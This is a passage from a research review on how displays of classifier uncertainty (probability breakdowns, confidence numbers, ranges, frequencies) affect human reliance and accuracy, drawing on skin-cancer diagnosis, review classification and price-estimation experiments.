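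Calibration also doesn't readily explain why the shades increased switching with classifiers A and B but reduced it with C. The reliance model may explain this. People who see only a label don't know how confident the classifier is about a particular photograph, so they go by their own confidence and the classifier's record. The feedback would teach them to ignore classifier A and follow classifier C. People who see the shades can judge each photograph separately, so they might follow A when it looks confident and disregard C when it looks unsure. The researchers propose something similar for C, but not for A. If this account is right, people who saw a single label were protected from classifier A because they had no reason to make exceptions. Calibration could still matter, because it would affect whether the exceptions were good ones.

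To test the calibration explanation, researchers would need to hold accuracy constant and change only the probabilities. Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good* and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) report experiments that vary calibration, though on other tasks.

Classifier A's shades may also have been poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a different fault from bad calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier can report the same confidence every time. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, isolated this property. They asked 110 people which of four colours was the most common in a moving field of dots, then showed them an AI's answer with a confidence score. Four of the AI assistants were right 66% of the time. They differed in how likely a randomly chosen correct answer was to have a higher score than a randomly chosen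 wrong one:

| AI accuracy | Chance that the correct answer has the higher score | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The last assistant was about as accurate as the participants, yet people did better with it than with three of the four more accurate ones. A low-accuracy classifier can therefore be very useful if its confidence separates good advice from bad. Li and Steyvers showed participants only the top label and its probability, so their result does not cover the runners-up. Still, it suggests that low accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the trouble with classifier A.

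### Later comparisons

No one seems to have directly replicated the sixteen-label experiment. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison, but on reasoning problems. In a preregistered study, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) showed one group only the AI's recommendations and another group the recommendations with a representation of the model's uncertainty. The extra information improved neither participants' decisions nor their understanding of the AI. When the researchers added guidance about what people and the AI could each do, participants more often relied on themselves when that was the right choice, and their decisions improved somewhat.

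This agrees with the accuracy result for classifier B and doesn't contradict the other two, since gains on some cases can offset losses on others. Schäfer and colleagues found signs that the difficulty and type of case affected performance. Their result also suggests that people may need help deciding what to do once they know the model is unsure.

People may also ignore much of a display when it seems to confirm their view. In the drop-out study, Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. The study used explanations, but if people treat shaded labels the same way, they could miss a warning that an answer they share with the classifier is doubtful.

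A 2026 experiment bears on the use of shades instead of numbers. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customer emails from eight options that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each option and the other a traffic light. For two emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second:

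| Scores of the first and second replies | Lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

People who saw the lights were less likely than people who saw the scores to find the correct second option when the colours differed, but more likely when the colours were the same. There was only one email of each kind, so the emails' wording could account for part of the difference, and the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right. Still, the results suggest that where a designer sets the cutoff between two colours can affect whether people consider the second option. The green shades in the 2023 experiment also had cutoffs, so people might have switched answers differently if the breakdown had shown exact percentages.

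## How runner-up labels and the size of the lead steer a diagnosis

An earlier study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), reports which label people switched to, which the sixteen-label experiment left open. In it, 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions. The participants included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Each photograph showed one of seven conditions. Three were malignant or early forms of cancer (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group made up of actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma). The other four were benign: ordinary moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions.

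Participants worked through batches of 28 photographs, four of each condition. For each photograph they gave a diagnosis, received one of four kinds of help, and then gave a second diagnosis. Three kinds of help came from the same image classifier, a network called ResNet34, and one came from people:

| Help | What participants saw | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
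| Seven probabilities | the classifier's probability for every condition | 4.6 seconds | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| One probability | the classifier's probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | no improvement |
| Similar images | the four most similar photographs of each condition | 16.5 seconds | no improvement |
| Human answers | how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each condition | 4.5 seconds | improved |

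Showing the seven probabilities raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 15.2. The researchers averaged each person's answers before comparing them, so this interval avoids the problem of repeated answers that affects the sixteen-label experiment. A second look at the photograph can't explain the gain, because people also got one with the two kinds of help that made no difference.

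No group saw only the classifier's top label, so the study cannot show that a breakdown works better than a single label. The malignancy number is no substitute for that missing group, but the comparison does show that the display has to fit the task. The researchers scored participants on naming one condition out of seven. "84% malignant" might settle a choice between a melanoma and a mole, but it can't help someone choose between a melanoma and a basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant.

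People paid attention to the chance of cancer. They switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a malignancy probability of about 17%, although nobody had told them to treat a missed cancer as the worse mistake.

The similar images may also have failed because of their design. Participants saw equal numbers of photographs from every condition, so they couldn't tell from the selection which condition the classifier favoured. They looked at fewer of the images over time. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) reports a better result from a system that retrieved six images per case. Someone who sees five melanomas and one mole can treat them as a rough probability breakdown. The most common diagnosis among the six was right 89% of the time, and the nine participants' accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

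### Which label people switched to

Participants who changed their diagnosis after seeing the seven probabilities almost always switched to the top label. Users who can rule out the top label but not the runner-up have the most to gain from a breakdown. They should sometimes switch to the runner-up, but participants hardly ever did.

People's first diagnosis differed from the classifier's top label in 1,313 answers, and they switched to the top label in 685 of them (52%). When they kept their first diagnosis instead, the classifier had usually ranked it second or third. The runners-up thus seem to have supplied few new answers. Seeing them may mainly have reassured people about an answer they already had.

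When people keep a diagnosis that the model ranks second, the ranking may not be the reason, because they might have kept it anyway. Suppose a dermatologist notices clear signs of basal cell carcinoma in a lesion that the classifier labels a melanoma. The classifier has learned from similar photographs, so it will probably still rank basal cell carcinoma high. The dermatologist has good reason to keep that diagnosis whether or not the screen shows it in second place.

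Tschandl and colleagues charted the rank of each person's final diagnosis. People who switched nearly always chose the first-ranked diagnosis, whatever the rank of the one they abandoned. To find out whether the rank itself matters, researchers would need to compare how often people gave up second-ranked and fifth-ranked diagnoses. A cleaner test would hide the runners-up from half of the participants.

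### The lead over the user's own diagnosis

People also switched more often when the top label had a large lead over their own diagnosis. Take a dermatologist who thinks a lesion is three times as likely to be a mole as a melanoma, and two possible outputs from the classifier:

| Melanoma | Mole | Benign keratosis | Melanoma's lead over mole | Combined odds | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
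| 50% | 40% | 10% | 10 points | 2.4 to 1 for mole | mole |
| 85% | 5% | 10% | 80 points | 5.7 to 1 for melanoma | melanoma |

The combination formula multiplies the dermatologist's odds by the classifier's to get the combined odds. By this formula, the dermatologist should keep the diagnosis in the first case and change it in the second. Participants switched more often when the lead was large, which is the correct direction under the formula.

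However, a large lead nearly always comes with a high probability for the top label. A lead of 80 points is possible only if the top label has at least 80%. People might have looked only at that number, in which case "melanoma, 85%" would have worked as well as the full breakdown. To test this, an experimenter could keep melanoma at 50% and give the mole 40% in some cases and 5% in others, with the remainder spread over the other conditions. If people switched more often when the mole had 5%, the runner-up's number must have influenced them.

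### Experience and confidence

Participants with less than a year of practice in examining skin through a dermatoscope changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. Less experienced participants also tended to gain more accuracy, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and benefit was −0.18, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in benefit between people.

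Confidence in the first diagnosis made a bigger difference. The researchers judged confidence by timing the answers rather than asking people, and counted a diagnosis as confident if the person gave it faster than their own average.

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: share of diagnoses changed | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Experts who disagreed with the top label: share changed | 29.8% | 53.9% |
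| Experts: change in accuracy | −0.7 points | +13.4 points |

Tschandl and colleagues concluded that experts who feel confident should ignore the classifier or not use it at all, which is a strong recommendation to base on 15 experts. The estimated effect of −0.7 points has an interval from −6.8 to 5.4, so the breakdown might have noticeably helped or harmed confident experts. Fast answers may also have been more common on easy photographs, where experts were already right and had little to gain. The least experienced participants tended to accept the classifier's output when it contradicted them, even if they had answered quickly.

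In a smaller test, 11 doctors unknowingly reassessed patients they had already examined in person, this time with the seven probabilities. Their share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. They switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it for 7 of 45 benign lesions, and made no such switch for malignant ones. The doctors also worked from photographs the second time, so the probabilities may not account for all of the change.

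### Falsified probabilities

The researchers also recruited 155 people to test what happens when the breakdown is wrong. On some photographs where the classifier had the right answer, they rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong condition came top. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the genuine probabilities, but lost 6.3 points compared with working alone when the probabilities were falsified. The falsified probabilities reduced accuracy at every level of experience, including among experts.

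A wrong output can reduce accuracy only if people abandon correct first answers. Some participants did so even though the screen showed their own diagnosis with its probability, so the full list was not enough to protect them. But the rearrangement had made the rest of the list useless, because it left the top probability as high as it would be for a correct answer and gave the true condition one of the lower probabilities more or less at random. When a classifier makes a mistake of its own, the right answer may be only slightly less probable than the wrong one, and users can take the small lead as a warning.

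Tschandl and colleagues meant the falsified outputs to represent deliberate attacks and out-of-distribution cases. In a milder out-of-distribution case from their own data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs that patients had taken themselves, some of which were blurred or showed kinds of lesion absent from the training data. A classifier that is wrong about half the time poses a different problem from falsified outputs that are always wrong and appear confident.

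The test shows that a wrong breakdown can mislead experts, but not whether it misleads them more or less than a wrong single label would, because nobody saw a falsified single label.

### Later studies of skin diagnosis

Two later studies used the same test photographs and seven conditions. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues showed 89 dermatologists the seven probabilities from one of two models. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), Yan, Yu and colleagues showed 41 clinicians the seven probabilities from a newer model, PanDerm, as bars with numbers. In both studies people first answered alone, and neither had a group that saw only the top label.

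| Study | People alone | People with breakdown | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Barata and colleagues, standard model | 68.0% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| Barata and colleagues, retrained model | 68.0% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | 69% | 80% | 81% |

The first 77.7% is the model's average accuracy over the seven conditions, which is its expected accuracy on batches with equal numbers of each. The two figures for Barata and colleagues' models come from all 1,511 photographs, which include a larger share of ordinary moles than the dermatologists' batches did, so that comparison is rougher.

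In all four rows, people who saw the breakdown were about as accurate as the model alone. They didn't always choose the top label, so overruling the model must have corrected about as many errors as it introduced. Clinicians could have reached the same accuracy seeing only the top label if they had followed it as readily as they followed the top row of a breakdown, but whether they would have is unknown.

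The individuals in the table gained almost nothing over the model, although a larger gain was possible. Tschandl and colleagues averaged, by computer, the classifier's probabilities with the answers of small groups of three to five people. The combined answer was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the classifier and 73.7% for the groups. One person could not expect to gain as much, because a group's answers contain more information.

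Barata and colleagues' comparison is useful because the display stayed the same while the probabilities changed. Their standard model had learned to predict the diagnosis. They retrained it with a table of rewards and penalties, written by dermatologists, in which some mistakes cost more than others. The retrained model produced much flatter breakdowns. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero when one label has 100% and rises as the probabilities spread out:

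entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p) over all labels

The standard model's breakdowns had a median entropy of 0.30 bits, about that of a 95% and 5% split (0.29), while the retrained model's had a median of 1.46 bits, about that of a 50%, 30% and 20% split (1.49). Even the standard model's probabilities were more spread out when it was wrong, with a median of 1.13 bits, so its breakdowns contained a warning of possible error that the falsified ones of 2020 lacked.

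Dermatologists' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the standard model and 12.0 with the retrained one. Barata and colleagues suggest that the retrained model helped more because it was less overconfident. But its top label was also right more often for two cancers. It recognised 79.5% of melanomas, compared with 61.4% for the standard model, and 87% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with about 80%. Melanomas made up 20% of the test photographs and basal cell carcinomas 10%, so these improvements alone would raise the model's accuracy by about 4.4 points if the two models did equally well on everything else. The dermatologists' accuracy with the two models differed by 4.6 points, so better labels could account for nearly all of the difference, and the less confident probabilities may have contributed little.

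In Yan and colleagues' study, the benefit again depended on skill. Accuracy rose by 17 points for the least competent clinicians, 12 for the middle group and 6 for the most competent. The researchers measured competence with a test on the same website, which is more reliable than counting years of practice.

In a second study by the same researchers, 37 health professionals diagnosed photographs of 128 skin conditions, then saw a list that always gave the model's three most likely diagnoses. Three dermatologists scored the answers from 1 to 4. The average score rose from 2.83 to 3.08 after participants saw the list, well short of the model's own 3.6. General practitioners and other non-specialists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses, and people with dermatology training changed 12.9%. The second task was far harder than the first, and a user who has never considered a condition may hesitate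 to choose it from a list, so comparing the two studies doesn't establish that people make better use of seven probabilities than of three names.

The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) covered 53 studies of skin cancer diagnosis published up to August 2022. Some of these also tested clinicians who had a model's help, and several found an improvement. But many asked only whether a lesion was malignant or whether it was a melanoma, which leaves two labels and no further runners-up to show. In one, 12 German dermatologists separated melanomas from moles, and with the model's help the share of melanomas they recognised rose from 59.4% to 74.6%.

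### Why the same percentage can feel larger

Research on everyday judgements of chance gives reason to expect that runners-up affect how people read the top label's probability. *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) described situations in which an event's probability stayed the same, but the other outcomes either each had a small probability or included one with a large probability. Some participants rated the event's likelihood on a verbal scale from "impossible" to "certain", and others gave a percentage.

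| Event | Chance | Scattered rivals | Strong rival | Rating in words: scattered, strong | Rating in numbers: scattered, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You win a raffle | 21 of 88 | 15, 14, 13, 13, 12 | 52, 6, 5, 2, 2 | 6.1, 5.3 | 3.3, 3.1 |
| A child draws a chocolate-chip cookie | 2 of 9 | seven other kinds, one of each | seven of one other kind | 4.2, 3.1 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| A certain student cleaned a classroom | 30 of 50 | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 20 | 13.9, 11.9 | 12.3, 11.7 |

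People rated the first two events on 11-point scales and the third on a 21-point scale. For all three events, those who answered in words felt surer when the rivals were scattered, while those who answered in numbers showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to people having two ways of judging chance: when they work out a probability, they correctly compare the event with all its rivals together, but their gut feeling comes from comparing it with the strongest rival alone.

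The classroom example most resembles a classifier's output because the student in question is the most likely candidate in both versions. As breakdowns, the first version would be 60%, 14%, 10%, 10% and 6%, and the second would be 60% and 40%. The top label has the same probability in both, but it leads the runner-up by 46 points in the first and 20 in the second.

The split between verbal and numerical ratings is not clear-cut. The numerical ratings shifted in the same direction as the verbal ones in all three cases, and the effect differed significantly between the two scales only for the cookies. Windschitl, Young and Jenson, in *Likelihood judgment based on previously observed outcomes*, later found that the effect also appeared in numerical estimates when people had learned the frequencies by watching outcomes. *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty*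 (2001) reports three more experiments with hypothetical raffles that replicated the effect on gut feeling.

One of the 1998 studies gave people the percentages directly. Participants imagined living in a coastal town and saw a weather map on which a hurricane had a 27% chance of striking it. One map gave the other sections of coast chances of 17%, 17%, 16%, 15%, 5% and 3%, while a second map gave them 70% and 3%. People were more concerned when the remaining risk was spread over more sections (7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.1), but they were equally inclined to leave town (7.3 on both maps). Behaviour did change when real prize money was involved. Of 80 people choosing between two raffles with equal odds, 65% avoided the one in which another person held seven of the 25 places.

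Windschitl and Wells also asked people which one rival's ticket count they would most like to see. Of the 137 who had a preference, 118 chose the strongest rival. Users of a probability breakdown may likewise look first at the runner-up in the second row, but a dermatologist whose own diagnosis is fourth on the list would learn more from the fourth number.

People's confidence in their own visual judgements seems to follow a similar rule. In Li and Ma's (2020) *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, people sorted visual stimuli into three categories, and the gap in probability between the two likeliest categories predicted their confidence better than the probability that their choice was right. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) reached the same conclusion with clouds of coloured dots in *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals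 the nature of confidence computation*. But when they changed the dot counts from 98, 84 and 48 to 98, 72 and 72, people identified the most common colour more often, yet felt less confident. That colour's margin over the next most common had grown from 14 dots to 26, so a rule based on the actual margin would predict more confidence. Their preferred model instead applies the rule to people's noisy impressions of the counts. A printed percentage leaves less room for such noise, so these results may not carry over to a probability display.

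Feeling surer of the top label when the remaining probability is spread over several others is a mistake for someone who has only the model's percentages, because a label at 60% is equally likely to be right either way. It can be reasonable for someone with their own evidence, because the top label is harder to overturn when no single rival is strong. Suppose a dermatologist, judging from her own evidence alone, finds the runner-up twice as likely as any other condition. If the model gives the top label 60% and the runner-up 40%, combining her evidence with the model's percentages puts the runner-up ahead, at 57%. If the model's percentages are 60%, 14%, 10%, 10% and 6%, the top label stays ahead, at 53%.

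A long list might also raise confidence in the top diagnosis simply because it includes implausible ones. In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl found across six experiments that adding implausible alternatives often made people judge the main outcome more likely. The effect appeared in bets and verbal ratings but not in numerical ratings, and it was stronger under time pressure. A seven-way breakdown often has several rows near zero, and clinicians in the 2020 study spent under five seconds on it.

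No one seems to have tested either effect with a model's output. A simple experiment could show every participant the same top label with the same probability, vary only how the remaining probability is divided and how many near-zero rows appear, and record both how sure people feel and whether they change their answer. Recording changed answers is essential because the hurricane maps changed people's concern but not their willingness to leave.

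## Adding one number or a spread, and how it is drawn

Every breakdown puts a probability on the top label, and that number might account for much of the breakdown's effect. Experiments with only two possible answers can test this. Someone deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake already has both answers in mind, so "fake, 70%" gives them a number but no new label. One earlier experiment used a cruder number, the model's overall accuracy.

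### One figure for the whole model

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up an equal number of fake ones. The model was a simple linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Eighty people used each display, and each person gave one answer for each of 20 reviews.

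| Display | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and shading on the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Adding the accuracy statement to the label raised people's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, slightly more than adding the label to the review had. But people could hardly tell the reviews apart by themselves, so their accuracy on this task mostly reflects how often they agreed with the model. If they agreed equally often with its right and wrong labels, the statement must have raised agreement from about 66% to about 83%.

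Lai and Tan also told other participants, falsely, that the same model was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Agreement with the model fell only slightly as the claimed accuracy fell. When half the reviews are fake, a model that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so people who read "50%" had reason to ignore its labels. They still followed the labels more than people who saw no figure, and did significantly better.

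Irrelevant shading had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan shaded ten words at random, people agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more than when they saw only its predicted label. Agreement was 78.7% when the shading marked the influential words, so the real information had some effect, but much of the increase over the label alone occurred without it.

When the statement giving "50%" also said that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement was about 10% lower than with the percentage alone, and not significantly different from agreement with no figure. Because the model was actually right 87% of the time, the clearer wording also made people about 7% less accurate.

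### A number for each case

An overall figure is the same for every review, so it can't help a user decide which labels to doubt. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a separate figure for each case. Its 72 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the display showed the model's confidence as the number of times out of ten it would be right. People switched to the model's answer more often when this number was high, but their accuracy did not improve.

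People could respond sensibly to the number without doing any better. With two labels, the top label always has at least a 50% probability, so overruling a well-calibrated model helps only if the user has information that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that the benefit may depend on whether people have enough knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors.

Later results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids to decision-making and found that showing the model's confidence helped people follow the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Detailed explanations and prompts to think about one's own confidence made little difference. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model and its uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model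 in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. In half of those 30, the score indicated low uncertainty, so it gave the experts no reason to disagree. Nobody did the task without scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores made experts more or less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that showing a number for each case can raise accuracy. Its 445 participants, recruited through the research website Prolific, each judged 40 people from tables of facts about them. Each participant decided either whether these people had a high income, whether they were good credit risks or whether they would pass a class. One group saw only the facts, a second also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the facts and the prediction with a picture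 of its probability. For each decision, participants answered once, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then learned whether they had been right.

Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy a great deal (t = 9.91), and adding the probability raised it a little further (t = 2.36, p = 0.049). The groups were about the same size, so the ratio of the t values is roughly the ratio of the gains, which means the probability added about a quarter as much as the prediction had. The p-value is only just below 0.05, but it already includes a correction for comparing three groups, and the researchers had registered the hypothesis in advance. The confidence ratings of people who saw the probability also better matched how often they were right. They took no longer to answer, so they weren't simply being more careful.

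It is less clear how the number helped. The model was right on 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the task, and nearly everyone did worse. Only 2 of 150 people who saw the bare prediction were more accurate than the model, compared with 7 of 148 who saw the probability. People would therefore also have scored higher if the display had merely persuaded them to copy the model more often. Ruling this out would require comparing over-reliance and under-reliance separately, but the published tests cover accuracy, confidence and response time.

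The participants also had no information that the model lacked, and Marusich and colleagues expect that experts with knowledge of their own might gain more.

### A range around one probability

In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed all 600 participants a prediction and a probability, and varied only the presentation. Half saw a single probability and half saw what the researchers call a distribution. Within each half, some saw a needle and others saw a dotplot, which represents probabilities with dots.

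This distribution was a range of possible values for one label's probability, such as 60% to 80% for "good credit", rather than a probability breakdown. Since there were only two labels, the single probability was already the full breakdown.

The researchers produced the range by making 100 copies of each case and adding a little random noise to each copy. The model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), gave a probability for every copy. The range covered the middle 95% of those probabilities.

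Accuracy was about the same with a single probability as with a range (p = 0.60), and with a needle as with a dotplot (p = 0.69). The researchers had predicted that the range would help and that dotplots would show it best.

Probability theory offers a reason for the first of these results. The chance that a label is correct is the average of its probability over all the copies:

probability of the label = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀) ÷ 100

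If the average is 70%, the label has a 70% chance of being right whether the copies range from 65% to 75% or from 45% to 95%, so someone who must answer now should make the same choice in both cases. Participants in this experiment could not look for more facts before deciding. The range would be more useful to someone who could, because a wide range means that small changes to the case would change the model's output.

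Marusich and colleagues conclude that the benefit of showing uncertainty doesn't depend much on how it is drawn. The two null results support this, but the second experiment had no group that saw only the prediction, so the evidence that showing a probability helps at all comes from the first experiment, which used one kind of picture.

The researchers also stress that the uncertainty they showed was of high quality, and they used the true labels to check this. For each case they calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the probabilities:

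Brier score = [(truth − p₁)² + … + (truth − p₁₀₀)²] ÷ 100

If the truth is 1, the score is 0.2² = 0.04 when every copy gives a probability of 80%, and 0.8² = 0.64 when every copy gives 20%. The researchers report that scores were low for cases the model got right and high for cases it got wrong, and that a score of about 0.25 separated the two almost perfectly.

With two labels, however, that separation is nearly automatic. A prediction is right when the model gives the true label more than 50%, which also puts the squared difference below 0.5² = 0.25, while a probability under 50% makes the prediction wrong and puts the difference above 0.25. Even a badly overconfident model would pass this check, so it is weak evidence that the displayed probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers write that using their method without the true labels would be "reckless and naive". A system in everyday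 use would not have those labels, so it may not produce the gain seen in the first experiment.

### Persuasion or information

A range or distribution has more to offer when people estimate a quantity. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents for flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After three practice flats, participants estimated the rent of seven more from their floor area and number of bedrooms, saw a model's prediction, and estimated again. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a curve showing how likely the model considered each rent:

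| Curve | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Narrow bell | $80 |
| Wide bell | $250 |
| Lopsided, with a long tail to the right | $250 |
| Two peaks | $250 |

The researchers drew these shapes by hand and centred every curve on the same prediction. People who saw the narrow bell ended up closest to the prediction, and the other three groups who saw a curve ended up at least as close as people who saw only the prediction. McGrath and colleagues concluded that showing uncertainty is an effective way to persuade people to agree with a model.

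The word "persuading" fits because people who used the curves as information should have responded to them differently. Suppose someone guesses $2,000 and their own guesses have a standard deviation of $250. If the model's errors are independent of theirs, the best estimate moves towards the model's prediction by this share of the gap:

share = (own standard deviation)² ÷ [(own standard deviation)² + (model's standard deviation)²]

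If the model predicts $2,400, someone who started at $2,000 should move 91% of the way towards it with the narrow bell and 50% with the wide one, to about $2,363 and $2,200. If the curve instead has two peaks, say at $2,160 and $2,640, the true rent is unlikely to be near $2,400, and the same person should move towards the lower peak. Yet the people who saw two peaks ended up at least as close to the average as those who saw no curve.

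The people who saw a prediction without a curve may also have been right to follow the model less, if they imagined a standard deviation above $250. Everyone had first read a tutorial with examples of all four kinds of uncertainty, so this group knew that the model might be unsure but not how unsure.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the conclusion implies. A test for differences among the five groups in how far people's final estimates were from the prediction gave p = 0.0715, which McGrath and colleagues call marginal. The groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved their estimates (p = 0.17). The study did not establish an effect, though with about 19 people per group it could easily have missed a real one.

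The study also had no independent measure of accuracy, because the researchers counted the model's prediction as the true rent. The three people whose estimates were closest to that prediction received a $30 bonus, so copying the model was the best strategy, although participants had seen it predict wrongly in the practice round.

A later experiment suggests that people do use the width of a range when they can compare wide and narrow ones. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, had 80 people estimate the prices of 12 houses each, before and after advice in the form of a range. The ranges extended from 3% to 90% on either side of their midpoint. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

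weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (midpoint of range − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the midpoint. For people whose first estimate lay outside the range, the fitted weight fell from about 0.87 with the narrowest ranges to about 0.57 with the widest. (These figures are for the half of the participants who had learned that the uncertainty came from natural variation in prices. Those who had learned that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge reacted in much the same way.) When the first estimate lay inside the range, the weight was about 0.3 whatever the width.

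The results of the two experiments could be explained by how much variety each participant saw. Each participant in the rent study saw curves of only one shape and width, and someone who has seen only wide curves may not know that they are wide. In the house-price study, each participant saw 12 ranges, most of them different. Users of a breakdown are in a similar position to the house-price participants, since they see the model's probabilities vary from case to case. However, everyone in the house-price study saw a range, so that study cannot show whether adding a range makes people follow a model more than they would follow a prediction alone.

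Other kinds of added detail also increase agreement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people judging cases from census and student records followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of each token in a language model's answers made people agree with the answers more often but didn't help them detect errors.

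Some people may be easier to persuade in this way than others. *Is Uncertain Data Less Believable?* (2025) found that adding uncertainty to a chart makes it harder to read, which makes people less willing to change their minds. But people who are good with numbers also trust the chart more, which makes them more willing. In the rent study, 94 of the 95 participants said they had at least some understanding of probability, so the increase in trust may have outweighed the difficulty. A similar display might have less effect on the general public, or the opposite effect.

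### Percentages and frequencies

Clearer wording might help people who follow a number without weighing it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested three ways of stating the same model's confidence. They asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions (3 melanomas and 12 harmless moles) were cancerous, once before seeing the model's label and once after. The model was right about 12 of the 15 lesions, and participants' first answers were right 53% of the time.

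One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the model's raw confidence (for example, 82 for one lesion), and a third saw the calibrated confidence (72 for the same lesion). The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency: out of 100 similar samples, the model would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those would really be benign.

| Display | Did switching follow the model's confidence? | Switches to a wrong label |
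|---|---|---|
| No figure | no (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | no (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | no (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The last column covers cases in which the participant's first answer was right and the model's label was wrong. Only the people who saw frequencies switched more often when the model was more confident. This result comes from 103 disagreements among just 13 people, but the relationship was strong, and the groups that saw percentages showed no sign of it. The difference appeared only in behaviour, as people who saw frequencies did not say they understood the figures better.

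Calibrating the percentage had no clear benefit. Cao and colleagues note that calibration changed the figures by only about eight points on average, and that people may treat 94% and 85% alike.

However, the frequency sentence differs from the percentages in meaning as well as wording. A calibrated 72% means that of 100 similar lesions, 72 are benign. A model that always picks the likelier label would call all 100 benign. The sentence instead describes the model calling only 72 of them benign, then applies the 72% again to get 51. A reader could easily conclude that the lesion has a 51% chance of being benign.

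Using the percentage twice also exaggerates the differences between cases. At a calibrated confidence of 90%, the second number is 81, and at 60% it is 36, so a 30-point difference becomes a 45-point one and the lower number looks like a warning. People may have responded to these more dramatic numbers rather than to the frequency format. Showing people a sentence such as "of 100 lesions like this one, 72 are benign" would test the format by itself.

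None of the displays reduced switches to wrong labels, and the small differences between the groups could be chance (p = 0.72). The model's mistakes help to explain this. Its raw confidence averaged 88% over the 15 lesions and was 94%, 82% and 64% on the three it got wrong. The 94% was for a melanoma that the model called benign. Before they saw that label, 86% of participants had the right answer, and someone who followed the model's confidence perfectly would have given it up. The frequencies helped people respond to the model's confidence, but this protected them little because the model made only three mistakes and its confidence was high on one of them.

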